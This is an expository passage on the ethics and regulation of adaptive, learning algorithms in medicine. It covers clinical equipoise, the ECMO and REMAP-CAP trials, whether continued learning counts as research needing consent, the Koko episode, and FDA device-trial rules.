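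Suppose that some experts favor treatment A, others B and others C. A patient may see a doctor from any of these camps, and nobody thinks the doctor does wrong by following their own judgment. If it is permissible to give the patient any of the three, then on this view it is also permissible to choose among them by lottery, whatever the odds, because a lottery among acceptable options cannot be worse for the patient than the worst of them. Conventional trials sometimes use 2:1 randomization without anyone claiming that equipoise is lost.

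As results come in that favor A, some doctors who preferred B switch, while others wait for more evidence because they started with different views about the disease or the drug, so the A camp grows relative to the B camp. London proposes that the odds in an adaptive trial should match the relative sizes of these camps in an idealized health system, so that a participant's chance of receiving B equals the chance that a randomly chosen doctor there prefers B. As long as a responsible B camp remains, every participant gets a treatment that some informed experts think is best for them. If the trial stopped at the first sign of a difference, the remaining B doctors would still prescribe B, and nobody would learn anything from the results.

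London considers the objection that the experts' opinions could be averaged into one collective opinion, which would clearly favor A as soon as the odds moved. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this objection and credited it to a colleague named Woodbury. One reply is that averaging can make unrelated facts appear related. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that A is better and a 90% chance that it is hot in Beijing today, while another gives 10% to each. Both think the weather has nothing to do with the treatment, but in the averaged opinion, learning that it is hot in Beijing raises the probability that A is better from 50% to 82%. London also argues that no expert is obliged to follow the average, and that a profession in which everyone follows early results together will more often settle on a wrong answer.

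This is a good answer to the claim that unequal odds are wrong in themselves, and London claims no more for it. It does less to explain why the odds should move. Sim accepts that unequal odds are compatible with clinical equipoise, then asks how the imagined camps would be turned into numbers in a trial. Real algorithms do not count camps. The 80% in the Thompson sampling example came from one flat prior, and if every expert had started from that prior, every one of them would now recommend B. Experts who see the same data will still disagree only if they started from different priors. By the same formula, a doctor who had earlier seen A work in 14 of 20 patients would still rate A slightly higher, at 59% against 58% for B. London does say that a trial's design should represent both enthusiasts and skeptics, so designers could in principle build a panel of such doctors into the software,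 but they would then have to defend their choice of panel.

London also doesn't settle when a shrinking camp of doctors stops being reasonable, a problem he says every account of equipoise shares. The question matters most for algorithms that run indefinitely. If an algorithm always gives each treatment at least a 10% chance of being assigned, it will keep giving some patients A after the last responsible doctor has abandoned it, and London's argument will no longer justify those assignments. *The Real-World Ethics of Adaptive-Design Clinical Trials* (2017) also takes clinical equipoise as the main standard for these designs, but notes that arguments about them tend to focus on individual equipoise.

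### The newborn life-support trials

Doctors faced this problem with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which pumps a patient's blood through an artificial lung so that the real lungs can rest. By the early 1980s, Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan and two other centers had used it on 40 larger newborns who were close to death, and 28 had survived. The Michigan team wanted a randomized trial but did not want to withhold the machine from half the babies.

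Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, used a rule called randomized play-the-winner. It works like drawing from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. The researchers draw a ball to assign each baby and then put it back. They add an ECMO ball when a baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional care, and a conventional ball in the opposite cases.

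The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional care and died, which made the odds 3:1 in favor of ECMO. The next eight were all assigned to ECMO and survived. The researchers stopped randomizing after these ten babies, as planned, and gave ECMO to two more. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived to leave the hospital, though three died later, and the only baby on conventional care died.

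It was fairly likely that only one baby would receive conventional care. If ECMO always works and conventional care always fails, this urn will assign at most one of the first ten babies to conventional care 36% of the time. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls, but even with three pairs, only about three of the ten babies would have received conventional care, on average.

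The investigators concluded that the trial proved ECMO better, but they calculated the probability that it was superior by assuming, from past experience, that 90% of such babies died without it. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) recounts the criticism that the one baby on conventional care had been the sickest in the study, and that another hospital had just reported that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition survived on a gentler form of ventilation. Ware and colleagues in Boston decided that the evidence did not justify routine use of ECMO and began their own trial in 1986.

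Their design kept the odds even until four babies had died on one treatment, then gave every later baby the other. Ware preferred this to shifting the odds gradually, because that can mean a long period in which an occasional baby still gets the treatment that looks worse. Randomization stopped after 19 babies, when all nine on ECMO had survived and four of the ten on conventional care had died. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and 19 survived. Hospital records had suggested that about 85% of such babies would die on conventional care, but only 40% did. With ten babies, that gap could be chance, but it shows how shaky the assumption behind the Michigan proof was.

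Berry (1989) argued in *Comment*, a reply printed with Ware's article, that the earlier evidence was already sufficient and that it was unethical to give any of the Boston babies conventional care. He and Ware had seen the same data and disagreed. If equipoise depends on disagreement among experts, it clearly existed in 1986, although Berry would have said that one side was being unreasonable.

British doctors were still unconvinced in the 1990s. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports on 185 babies from 55 hospitals. Of the 93 assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. The organizers stopped enrollment early on the advice of an independent data monitoring committee. In *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (2002), Elbourne, Field and Mugford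 pooled all four randomized trials and found that ECMO cut the risk of death before discharge by a little more than half. Most of that evidence came from the UK trial. They also noted that the unusual designs of two of the trials had made them difficult to interpret.

The 1985 design probably saved lives in Michigan, where an even split would have put about five more babies on conventional care. But if all six babies on conventional care had then died and all six on ECMO had lived, the odds against such a split by chance would have been 923 to 1, and the result would have been much harder to dismiss. Macrae and Field (2016) write in *Our study 20 years on* that the poor quality of two early American trials held back the wider use of ECMO. At the death rates in the UK trial, about 24 more of its babies on conventional care would have lived with ECMO. It would be unfair to blame all of those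 deaths on the Michigan design, because British doctors also worried about cost and later disability, which a trial of 12 babies could not have settled.

### Committees and thresholds in REMAP-CAP

REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia in intensive care, uses shifting odds on a much larger scale. It began enrolling in 2016 and, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*, has recruited more than 13,000 patients in over 300 hospitals. It tests several kinds of treatment, called domains, at once, so one patient might receive random assignments for both an antibiotic and a steroid. The odds in each domain start even and shift as data on deaths within 90 days accumulate (Angus, Berry and colleagues, 2020, *The Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for Community-acquired Pneumonia (REMAP-CAP) study*).

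The investigators fixed the stopping rules in advance. They declare a treatment superior when the probability that it is the best in its domain passes 99%, and inferior when that probability falls below 1%. Two treatments count as equivalent if there is at least a 90% probability that the odds ratio for death lies between 0.8 and 1.2. A hospital can leave out a treatment if its doctors lack equipoise about it. For example, only hospitals that do not routinely give the flu drug oseltamivir take part in the arm without it.

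Under the trial's protocol, REMAP-CAP (2017), statisticians tell an independent safety board when a result crosses a threshold. The board checks that the result is valid and would normally then declare a conclusion, and the investigators drop the losing treatments. The board does not redesign the trial, but Angus and colleagues say it can override the algorithm when a decision is no longer acceptable. The protocol also hides the assignment odds from the hospitals and rules out extreme odds before a threshold is reached. If doctors could guess which treatment was ahead, they might prescribe it themselves instead of enrolling the patient.

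Keeping the data from doctors makes scientific sense, but London's defense assumes experts who are fully informed and still disagree. The doctors in REMAP-CAP may disagree partly because they have not seen the data. The board has seen the data and must decide whether an informed doctor could still reasonably choose the treatment that is behind. It relies mostly on the 99% threshold to decide this, and that number does not follow from the theory of equipoise.

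The ECMO results show that a 99% threshold is demanding, but that a trial can nearly reach it with very little evidence about one of the treatments. With flat priors, the 19 randomized babies in Boston give a 97.7% probability that ECMO was better. A 99% rule alone would have kept randomizing, although Ware thought that further randomization was hard to defend. The 12 Michigan babies give 98.9%, even though only one of them received conventional care. REMAP-CAP guards against this by enrolling many more patients and by changing the randomization odds little until there are enough data.

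Angus and colleagues say that a patient is safer on average inside such a trial than outside it, provided that the treatments really differ and that doctors outside the trial use them about equally. If 80% of outside doctors had already settled on the better treatment, a patient who enrolled with even odds of receiving it would be worse off.

### Patients no expert has an opinion about

Clinical equipoise depends on what experts would recommend for a particular patient. This is manageable to assess when the choice is between two antibiotics for pneumonia. But some algorithms, like the one that Kanrar and colleagues simulated, set different odds of receiving each treatment for different combinations of patient characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 kinds of patient. No specialist has a considered view on each kind, and a trial of 1,000 people would enroll, on average, about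 one patient of each.

REMAP-CAP already has a modest version of this problem. Its first four domains allowed 240 treatment combinations, and the investigators divided patients into four groups by whether they were in shock and whether they had influenza. That makes 960 pairings of treatment combination and patient group, but just over 500 people had enrolled by March 2020. In practice, hospitals judge equipoise one domain at a time, which works if the treatments do not interact much.

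London's test can still be applied if general opinions count. A doctor who recommends A for pneumonia would then count as recommending it for a 70-year-old with pneumonia and kidney disease, even if the doctor has never thought about that combination. Clinicians could decide which treatments are acceptable for each patient, ruling out any that the patient is allergic to, and the algorithm could set the odds of assignment only among the acceptable ones.

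The difficulty comes when the algorithm's estimate for a subgroup differs from the general view. Suppose that A looks good overall but bad in older patients with kidney disease. The doctors who favor A have not seen this evidence, so their disagreement with the algorithm is weak evidence of whether A is acceptable. But the estimate may not deserve much weight either, because with only a few such patients it depends mostly on the model's assumptions about how much they resemble everyone else. REMAP-CAP's statistical model borrows information between patient groups in this way. Its protocol treats a conclusion about one group as valid even if that group's own data might have given a different result, and requires the published report to state how much the conclusion relied on borrowing.

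Rare subgroups also stay in the early stage of the trial longer. If a subgroup makes up 5% of enrollment, 400 people must join before it has 20 members, ten on each treatment. Until then, unless the algorithm borrows data from other patients, the subgroup's odds stay close to even while most other participants are already getting the better treatment. Saxman's complaint about early participants then applies to these patients for most of the trial. Borrowing shortens the wait, but it can move them toward a treatment that works mainly in people unlike them.

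## Whether continued learning is research, and what patients must be told

Equipoise is a standard for trials, and the doctors who ran the ECMO studies and REMAP-CAP knew they were running trials. A hospital might instead buy a learning algorithm for ordinary care and let it choose treatments and learn from the results, with no protocol and no end date. If this is research, an ethics committee must normally review it and patients must normally agree to take part. If it is care, patients need only consent to treatment in the usual way, which for most decisions means talking to their doctor.

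### Practice, research and the Common Rule

American rules on research are based on the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1978. Congress had set up the commission after the public learned that government researchers had withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, for decades to study the disease. The report separates practice from research by purpose. Practice means interventions "designed solely to enhance the wellbeing of an individual patient or client" that have a reasonable expectation of success. Research is designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge, roughly, knowledge useful beyond the people it came from. A surgeon who improvises a technique to save one patient is practicing medicine. A team that compares two old drugs to find out which works better is doing research.

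The Common Rule, a regulation that most US federal agencies share, puts this distinction into law for studies that those agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The FDA has similar rules for studies of the products it regulates. An ethics committee must review a study unless it falls into an exempt category, and investigators must obtain informed consent unless the committee waives it under the rules. The Belmont Report says that any activity with an element of research should undergo review.

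These protections exist because the two purposes can conflict. A doctor in ordinary practice picks whatever seems best for the patient, but an investigator may have to turn away someone who would probably benefit from a trial because they do not meet the entry criteria. With a learning algorithm, a single dose can both treat the patient and supply a data point.

### The argument that pooled learning is research

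In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (2024), Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues argue that learning after deployment is research, and that the patients involved are research subjects, unless the algorithm learns only for the benefit of the patient whose data it uses. One of their reasons is that developers do research when they first train an algorithm on patient data. Training it further on the data of people who use it is the same process, so it should also count as research.

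This reason is sound but supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Developers often train on old records without identifying details, which US privacy law lets them use without each patient's authorization. If continued learning only had to follow the same rules as initial training, it might need no consent at all. Unlike initial training, though, continued learning changes an algorithm while it is affecting people's care, which is a reason for stricter rules.

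Sparrow and colleagues also ask who benefits from continued learning. A patient could get the same care from a version of the system that did not learn from their data, so the learning mainly serves later patients, which is a defining feature of research. This is less clear for patients who use a system for a long time. PowerED, the opioid program, had about 11 weekly interactions with each patient, so a patient's answers in the first week could improve their own calls in the tenth. But each patient's answers were a small part of the pooled data and mostly benefited other patients.

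Their argument is mainly about systems that learn from whatever data care produces, and it is much stronger for algorithms that explore. Thompson sampling sometimes gives a patient the treatment that looks worse, so the patient's treatment, and not only the later use of their data, partly serves other people. An algorithm built to do this cannot meet the Belmont Report's definition of practice, because its choices are not designed solely for the patient's benefit.

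Sparrow and colleagues' last main reason is the maker's incentives. A learning algorithm improves as more people use it, so its maker has a motive to get doctors to use it on patients who do not need it. The motive is strongest for people with rare conditions or from rarely studied groups, because their data are the most valuable. Makers might also want to exclude patients whose data would make the algorithm worse, even if the algorithm would help those patients. Drug companies also profit from extra patients, and nobody calls ordinary prescribing research for that reason. The particular danger with a learning system is that a patient's value to the maker can depend on how informative their case is, which has little to do with how much they need the product.

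Sparrow and colleagues argue that patients still need special protection when the regulator has approved in advance the ways in which the algorithm may change, because a plan to control a risk shows that the risk exists. Even an algorithm that only improves can cause errors, because doctors may keep the level of trust they formed when they first learned to use it. Continued learning can also lead to extra tests or visits that patients would not otherwise need, though Sparrow and colleagues concede that this worry is somewhat speculative.

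### One patient, many hospitals

The exception covers devices that learn from one person to treat that person, such as an implant that gets better at predicting its wearer's seizures. Sparrow and colleagues regard this as practice, or perhaps as quality improvement, the routine work of making a service run better. The weekly adjustments of the Montreal insulin app fit the description. But the exception no longer applies once the maker uses what the device has learned to improve other people's devices. This is true even of *federated learning*, in which each device or hospital trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model, because it protects privacy but still uses what is learned from one person to benefit others.

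If pooled learning is research, some designs become hard to defend even with committee review and consent. Suppose 90% of patients do best on 10 units of a drug and 10% do best on 6, and the model cannot tell the two groups apart. The dose that minimizes the average squared error is 9.6 units, which is nearly right for the larger group and much too high for the smaller one. If a hospital treats mostly patients from the smaller group, a model trained only on its own patients would learn a dose close to 6. By joining the pool, these patients would help train a model that gives people like them a worse dose. Ethicists generally accept that research need not benefit its subjects, but Sparrow and colleagues think it is very hard to justify asking people to take risks for a result like this.

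As a compromise, Sparrow and colleagues propose letting only a subset of devices learn, with ethics review and the other protections for research, and then passing on the results to the other devices. The rest of the patients would get most of the benefit without becoming research subjects. However, learning would be slower. If ten hospitals of equal size together treat 20 patients a month, trying two treatments on 25 patients each takes two and a half months when all ten take part, and 25 months when only one does. What the algorithm learned in one hospital may also be wrong for the other nine. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that the compromise does not settle how regulators should handle the updates.

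### Oversight that follows risk

Some ethicists think the line between research and practice is a poor guide to who needs protecting. In 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections objected to a project in which Michigan hospitals used a checklist to prevent catheter infections in intensive care. In the office's view, Johns Hopkins University, where project leader Peter Pronovost worked, should have treated the project as research on human subjects because the team systematically measured the results. Hospitals that adopted the same checklist without measuring the results would have faced no such objection. The office let the hospitals resume in early 2008.

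In 2013, Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass, Pronovost and colleagues published an ethics framework for the *learning health system*, which routinely produces knowledge in the course of care and uses it to improve. As Sparrow and colleagues describe it, the framework makes the need for outside oversight depend on an activity's risks and benefits, regardless of whether it is labelled research or care. *Learning health care systems*, by Wouters, van der Graaf and colleagues (2020), lists similar criticisms of the usual distinction between research and care. One is that patients treated by trainee doctors can face extra risk with none of the protections of research. Another is that many research projects get strict review even though they are no riskier than ordinary care.

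"Learning health system" covers different activities, which Wouters and colleagues separate by how much they affect patients. A hospital can make it easier to join conventional studies, or it can analyze routine records in the background, where the main added risk is to privacy. It can also let algorithms recommend treatments and revise the recommendations as outcomes arrive, as CancerLinQ, a project of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, is intended to do. Or it can randomize patients as part of routine care, and some supporters suggest having the algorithm assign patients at random among its highest-ranked options. The last two activities carry physical as well as informational risks, because a recommended treatment may cause harm or work less well than another. Wouters and colleagues noted in 2020 that early algorithmic projects were still small and ran under study protocols.

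If oversight depended on risk, PowerED would need fairly little, since its mistakes did little harm. An insulin algorithm that explored would need much more, even if it learned only from the patient it was treating. Sparrow and colleagues' rule partly reverses this, requiring research review for pooled learning from phone calls but not for single-patient insulin dosing. The insulin device would still be regulated, but the exemption shows that what the rule counts as research depends more on who benefits than on how dangerous the algorithm is.

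Sparrow and colleagues reply that learning activities can themselves need research protocols, especially when they burden patients. They also argue that the relationship matters as well as the risk, since a doctor is supposed to put the patient first, while the designer of an algorithm is trying to improve a model. Finally, they point out that calling the activity "learning" doesn't help patients who will get worse care after the next update. These replies show that the level of risk is not the only consideration, but they don't show that classifying the activity as research is the best way to address the others.

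A practical problem with judging by risk is deciding who should assess it. The maker knows the algorithm best but has a stake in the outcome, and the hospital may be the maker's customer or partner. An independent body would therefore have to review each system before anyone could declare it low-risk. Once that review is required, the two views differ mainly over whether patients must give specific consent to the learning.

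The learning health system has also been slow to arrive. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, wrote with Faden and colleagues in *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems* (2023) that reviews had found only a handful of US institutions doing this kind of research, mostly on a small scale. They blame weak incentives to share data, record systems built for billing, and research rules written for trials of experimental products. This suggests that reclassifying continued learning as care would remove only one of several obstacles.

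### The algorithm as trainee, and as perpetual research

The *American Journal of Bioethics* printed commentaries on Sparrow and colleagues' article in 2024. In *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*, Mitchell (2024) reports that Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, proposed thinking of an adaptive system as a learning member of staff. Senior doctors would supervise it as they supervise trainees. Weiss argues that machines and people both make mistakes, have biases and keep adapting, and that medicine has always taught through apprenticeship.

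The comparison with medical trainees exposes a weakness in Sparrow and colleagues' argument. Trainees learn from today's patients in order to treat future ones better. If benefit to later patients were enough to make learning count as research, it would be hard to explain why residency isn't considered research.

But supervision works for trainees partly because the supervisor knows more than they do and can ask them to explain their decisions. A doctor supervising an algorithm may not know what changed in the last update. In the Montreal insulin trial, clinicians approved every large dose change that the app referred to them. The app may have been right every time, or the clinicians may have been deferring to it, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which. A trainee also treats a limited number of patients, whereas a pooled model can repeat one mistake in every hospital that uses it.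 No hospital would let a trainee explore as Thompson sampling does, so the apprenticeship model suits algorithms that learn passively much better than ones that explore.

Aquino and Carter (2024), in *Adaptive Medical Machine Learning Models Should Not Be Classified as Perpetual Research*, also reject the research label, but they hold that such models need new regulatory solutions. Research that never ends does raise a difficulty for consent. Trial participants return to ordinary care when the trial ends. If a learning algorithm became the standard way of setting a dose, and its learning were research, every patient who needed that dose would be a research subject indefinitely. Refusing consent might then mean refusing the usual treatment. Makers could avoid this by offering a locked version to people who decline, which is close to what Sparrow and colleagues suggest, so the difficulty does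 not defeat their position.

Anyone who argues that continued learning is not research still has to say what oversight should replace research review. A separate interview study by Aquino, Rogers and colleagues (2024) concludes that device regulators, accreditation agencies, professional organizations and health services will need to coordinate and set up new ways to monitor adaptive changes. This would help with safety but might not settle what patients must be told, because device regulators mostly examine whether a product is safe and effective. Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, point out that neither the FDA's approach to medical software nor the EU's device regulation deals with informed consent. If ethics committees do not ask what patients know about the learning, it is unclear who would.

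### Information that goes out of date

Consent normally relies on a stable description of the treatment. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, describe two ways in which an adaptive algorithm undermines this. First, it changes over time, so a patient who returns to the same clinic after a year may get different treatment from nominally the same system. Second, if each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's patients, copies that started out identical may eventually give different answers for the same person and carry different risks.

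In PowerED, a simple statement to patients could quickly have become false. A leaflet written in the program's first weeks might have told them to expect a live counselor about one week in three, but later in the program the figure was about one week in six.

The risks can change as well as the odds. Hatherley and Sparrow cite a model for pneumonia patients that learned to rate people with asthma as low-risk. Asthma patients had done well in the records because hospitals treated them more intensively, so a hospital that acted on the model might have withheld the care that kept them alive. Developers can look for such errors in a locked model before anyone uses it, but an adaptive model can pick one up after patients have read the consent form. It can also suffer *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites earlier learning and the model's performance suddenly drops.

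Pooling the data keeps the copies identical, so one description can cover every hospital. But the copies will still change over time, and pooling brings back the problem of the minority whose best dose differs from the majority's. It may also be impractical where hospitals record data differently or cannot afford the computing equipment. Hatherley and Sparrow note that manufacturers may be unable to state a particular copy's specific risks, because nobody fully understands how it works.

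Hatherley and Sparrow do not think that every use of AI calls for special consent. They see little reason to treat adaptive decision support differently from the other tools that inform a doctor's recommendation, which patients are not usually told about. They see a problem when the algorithm helps to deliver the treatment, as in robotic surgery. Ursin and colleagues take a stricter view of AI that diagnoses without a physician's oversight, and think that not telling patients about it may amount to deceit.

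### What a form could truthfully say

Since a 2018 revision, the Common Rule has required investigators to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to join a study. The consent form must begin with a short summary of the key points. International guidelines on good clinical practice also ask investigators to tell participants the probability of being assigned to each treatment. In an adaptive trial these probabilities change, so investigators cannot give participants a figure that will stay correct. REMAP-CAP deliberately withholds the current probabilities even from its hospitals.

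A consent form can still describe the procedure and its limits. "Your chance of each treatment is at least 10%, and it depends on how earlier patients did" remains true as the odds change, provided the software enforces the minimum. It is also more honest than "a computer will choose the best treatment for you," because a careful reader can infer that the computer will sometimes choose a treatment that doesn't look best. It would be better still to say explicitly that patients may not receive the treatment that currently looks best, and to explain why.

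The form should also say where the data go. Ursin and colleagues list this among eight things to disclose when AI makes a diagnosis, along with the risk of bias, the risk of cyberattack and the right to a doctor's second opinion. When an algorithm pools data from many people, patients need to know that other people's results will affect their treatment and that theirs will affect other people's. Someone who withdraws should know whether the developer can remove their data's influence from the model or only stop collecting new data. European data protection law adds a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions, which Ursin and colleagues say applies in both research and ordinary care.

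Later versions are harder to describe because they do not exist yet. The Common Rule addresses this in part by requiring the consent form, where appropriate, to promise that participants will be told about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. Telling patients about every update would be absurd for an algorithm that updates nightly, so the committee would have to decide in advance which changes count. The Montreal trial had a similar rule for its clinicians, who had to approve any large change in the dose settings. A committee could likewise require a new conversation with patients if the odds or the measured rate of side effects moved beyond a stated range.

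Telling patients more about a bad design does not make it acceptable. A patient can sign a form that describes the 9.6-unit dose perfectly, and the dose can still be bad for them. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) urge bioethicists to separate questions about autonomy from questions about beneficence and justice when hospitals adopt AI.

### When a committee may waive consent

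Under the Common Rule, an ethics committee may waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, meaning that the expected harm is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. The study must also be impracticable without the waiver and, if it uses identifiable data, impracticable without the data in that form. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and investigators must inform participants afterward where appropriate. At the end of 2023, the FDA adopted closely matching conditions for studies of the products it regulates. Its regulations had previously allowed research without consent mainly in emergencies.

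A program that learns which reminder text gets people to take a walk could plausibly qualify as minimal-risk, but one that explores with insulin almost certainly could not. The difficult cases are in between, where the algorithm chooses among treatments that doctors already use. Califf and colleagues argued that many such studies add very little risk beyond that of ongoing care, and complained that neither the FDA nor the health department had guidance on when to classify them as minimal-risk.

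The risk that randomization adds depends on which treatment the patient would otherwise have received. Suppose treatment A succeeds in 40% of patients and treatment B in 60%. Assigning them by coin flip adds no risk if doctors outside the study use the two equally, but it raises the chance of failure by six percentage points if 80% of those doctors already prescribe B. A committee that looked only at whether doctors accept both treatments would miss this added risk.

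The SUPPORT trial showed that the choice between two accepted treatments can have serious consequences. It assigned 1,316 extremely premature infants in the United States to a lower or a higher range of blood oxygen, both within the range that doctors already used. Results published in 2010 showed that 19.9% of the lower group and 16.2% of the higher group died before leaving the hospital. Among survivors, severe eye disease affected 8.6% of the lower group and 17.9% of the higher. Parents had given consent, but in 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections criticized the consent forms for not adequately describing these risks. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health defended the trial. Investigators usually compare standard options because they suspect that the choice matters, so it is unsafe to assume that the choice is harmless.

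Sparrow and colleagues accept that a committee might waive consent for some adaptive systems, allow spoken consent, or treat agreement to use the system as covering its continued learning. They want committees to decide case by case until there is more experience. That seems right for now, although it will be hard for committees that may have no one who can judge how an algorithm will behave after it has changed.

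### Koko, and the dislike of experiments

In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the online mental health service Koko, announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to support about 4,000 people. Koko lets people describe a problem anonymously and get short replies from other users. The test covered about 30,000 messages, and the people replying could have GPT-3 draft a message under their supervision. Morris reported that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. But he wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." Koko withdrew the feature.

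Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge. It remains unclear whether the recipients knew beforehand, because the original account described what happened once they learned that a machine had helped write the messages. The Common Rule does not cover a private service that tests a feature on its users without federal money or a commitment to follow the rule, so there may have been no ethics committee required to ask what recipients were told. GPT-3 was not learning from the replies in Koko's test. A system that did learn from them could also fall outside the rule, and it would keep adjusting what it sent to people in distress.

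Some of the anger at Koko was about AI and secrecy, but some may have been about experimentation itself. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. Some participants read that the director had the steps printed on doctors' badges, others that he hung them on posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. Participants tended to rate either policy as appropriate and the experiment comparing them as less appropriate. The pattern held across nine areas, including health care, and was just as strong among people with more education and among relevant professionals.

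The researchers tested several explanations. Some participants seemed to think that experts should already know what works, and others that an experiment needs consent but a policy for everyone does not. Each explanation accounted for only part of the effect.

In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) offered a simpler account, at least for experiments by companies. They found that people do not dislike an experiment more than they dislike its worst condition. Someone who hates posters will object to a study that uses them, and someone who hates the alternative will object to the same study, so the experiment can be less popular on average than either policy. In five studies with 1,955 participants, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. People often disapproved of the experiment even when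 they approved of both policies, so the simpler account may explain some of the effect, but it doesn't explain all of it.

These were ratings of imagined cases, and patients facing a real decision may react differently. If the pattern holds for real decisions, a hospital that installs one untested dosing rule for everybody will meet less resistance than one that openly compares two. Developers would then have a reason to leave the word "experiment" out of the consent form, even though it is the word patients most need to see when an algorithm explores.

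## Permission to test a learning algorithm on patients

Some trials need a regulator's permission as well as an ethics committee's approval. In the United States, a developer needs the FDA's permission if the algorithm counts as a medical device and could seriously harm someone. In the European Union, national authorities review device trials.

Two imaginary trials show how much depends on what the algorithm does. In the first, software learns when to send people reminders to brush their teeth, as a real program called Oralytics did. In the second, software learns how much vasopressor, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure, to give patients in intensive care. Too little can deprive the organs of blood, and too much can cut off circulation to the fingers or the gut. In both trials, the developers pool data from all participants and want to update the treatment rule every week.

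### When software is a medical device

US law defines a medical device mostly by what its maker intends it to do. Software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is a device unless an exception applies. In 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, along with some software that advises health professionals. To be excluded, advisory software must not analyze medical images or signals from monitors. Professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

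The vasopressor software is clearly a device because it reads signals from a blood pressure monitor, and because a doctor with minutes to act cannot retrace its reasoning, especially if the algorithm has changed since last week. The tooth-brushing software is a device if its maker claims that it prevents gum disease, but the same code probably falls outside the FDA's device rules if the maker presents it as help with a daily habit.

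This gives makers a reason to choose their claims carefully. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, told the US health department that some makers avoid medical claims to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and that others have dropped promising tools because authorization is costly and complex. Developers also remove useful features such as time-sensitive alerts, according to the Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*. The foundation campaigns for lighter regulation, but the incentive it describes is real. None of these tactics would help the vasopressor developer, because setting the dose of a life-sustaining drug is a medical use however the developer describes it.

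### Significant and nonsignificant risk

*Investigational Device Exemptions* (2020), known as Part 812 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the FDA's rules for testing devices on people. An investigational device exemption (IDE) lets a study's sponsor, the company or person responsible for it, use a device the FDA has not authorized for sale. Unlike the Common Rule, Part 812 applies to private companies whether or not they take federal money.

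The sponsor first judges whether the study poses *significant risk*, meaning that the device could seriously endanger participants' health, safety or welfare. The definition names implants, devices that support or sustain life, and devices of substantial importance in treating disease, but it also covers any other device that could cause serious harm. The ethics committee reviews the sponsor's judgment, and the FDA can overrule both.

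If the tooth-brushing software is a device at all, its study almost certainly poses nonsignificant risk, so the developer does not have to apply to the FDA. It must get the ethics committee's approval, obtain consent, monitor the study, keep records, label the software as investigational and refrain from promoting it. If it does these things, the law treats the study as having an approved IDE.

The vasopressor study poses significant risk, so the developer must apply to the FDA for an investigational device exemption (IDE). The application includes all earlier evidence about the device and a full plan for the study. The study may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, or sooner if the agency approves it. To enroll patients who are too ill to consent under the FDA's emergency exception, the developer must file a separate IDE application for that study.

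PowerED, the opioid program, would be a harder case. A recorded phone call is harmless in itself, but choosing one over a live counselor could mean missing someone at risk of an overdose.

Part 812 does not prohibit exploration. The FDA can refuse a study if the risks to participants outweigh the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge gained, so the value of what is learned counts in the study's favor. The vasopressor developer would still have to show that the doses the software tries are not much worse than the ones doctors would choose. The easiest way to do this is to limit the software to the range of doses doctors already use.

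### Fifty-two changes a year

Once a significant-risk study is under way, what the sponsor must do depends on the kind of change it wants to make. The table follows *Supplemental applications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as of August 2026. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Change | What the sponsor must do | Example in the vasopressor trial |
|---|---|---|
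| Any change to the plan that no exception below covers | Get FDA approval first, and the ethics committee's where appropriate | Raising the highest dose the software may choose |
| A development of the device that does not significantly alter its design or basic principles of operation, or a protocol change that leaves safety and scientific soundness intact | Notify the FDA within 5 working days, with supporting evidence | Correcting how the software reads one brand of monitor |
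| A departure from the plan to protect a participant in an emergency | Report it within 5 working days of learning of it | A doctor gives a dose the protocol forbids in order to save a patient |
| A minor change to items such as monitoring procedures or consent materials | Include it in the annual report | Updating a phone number on the consent form |

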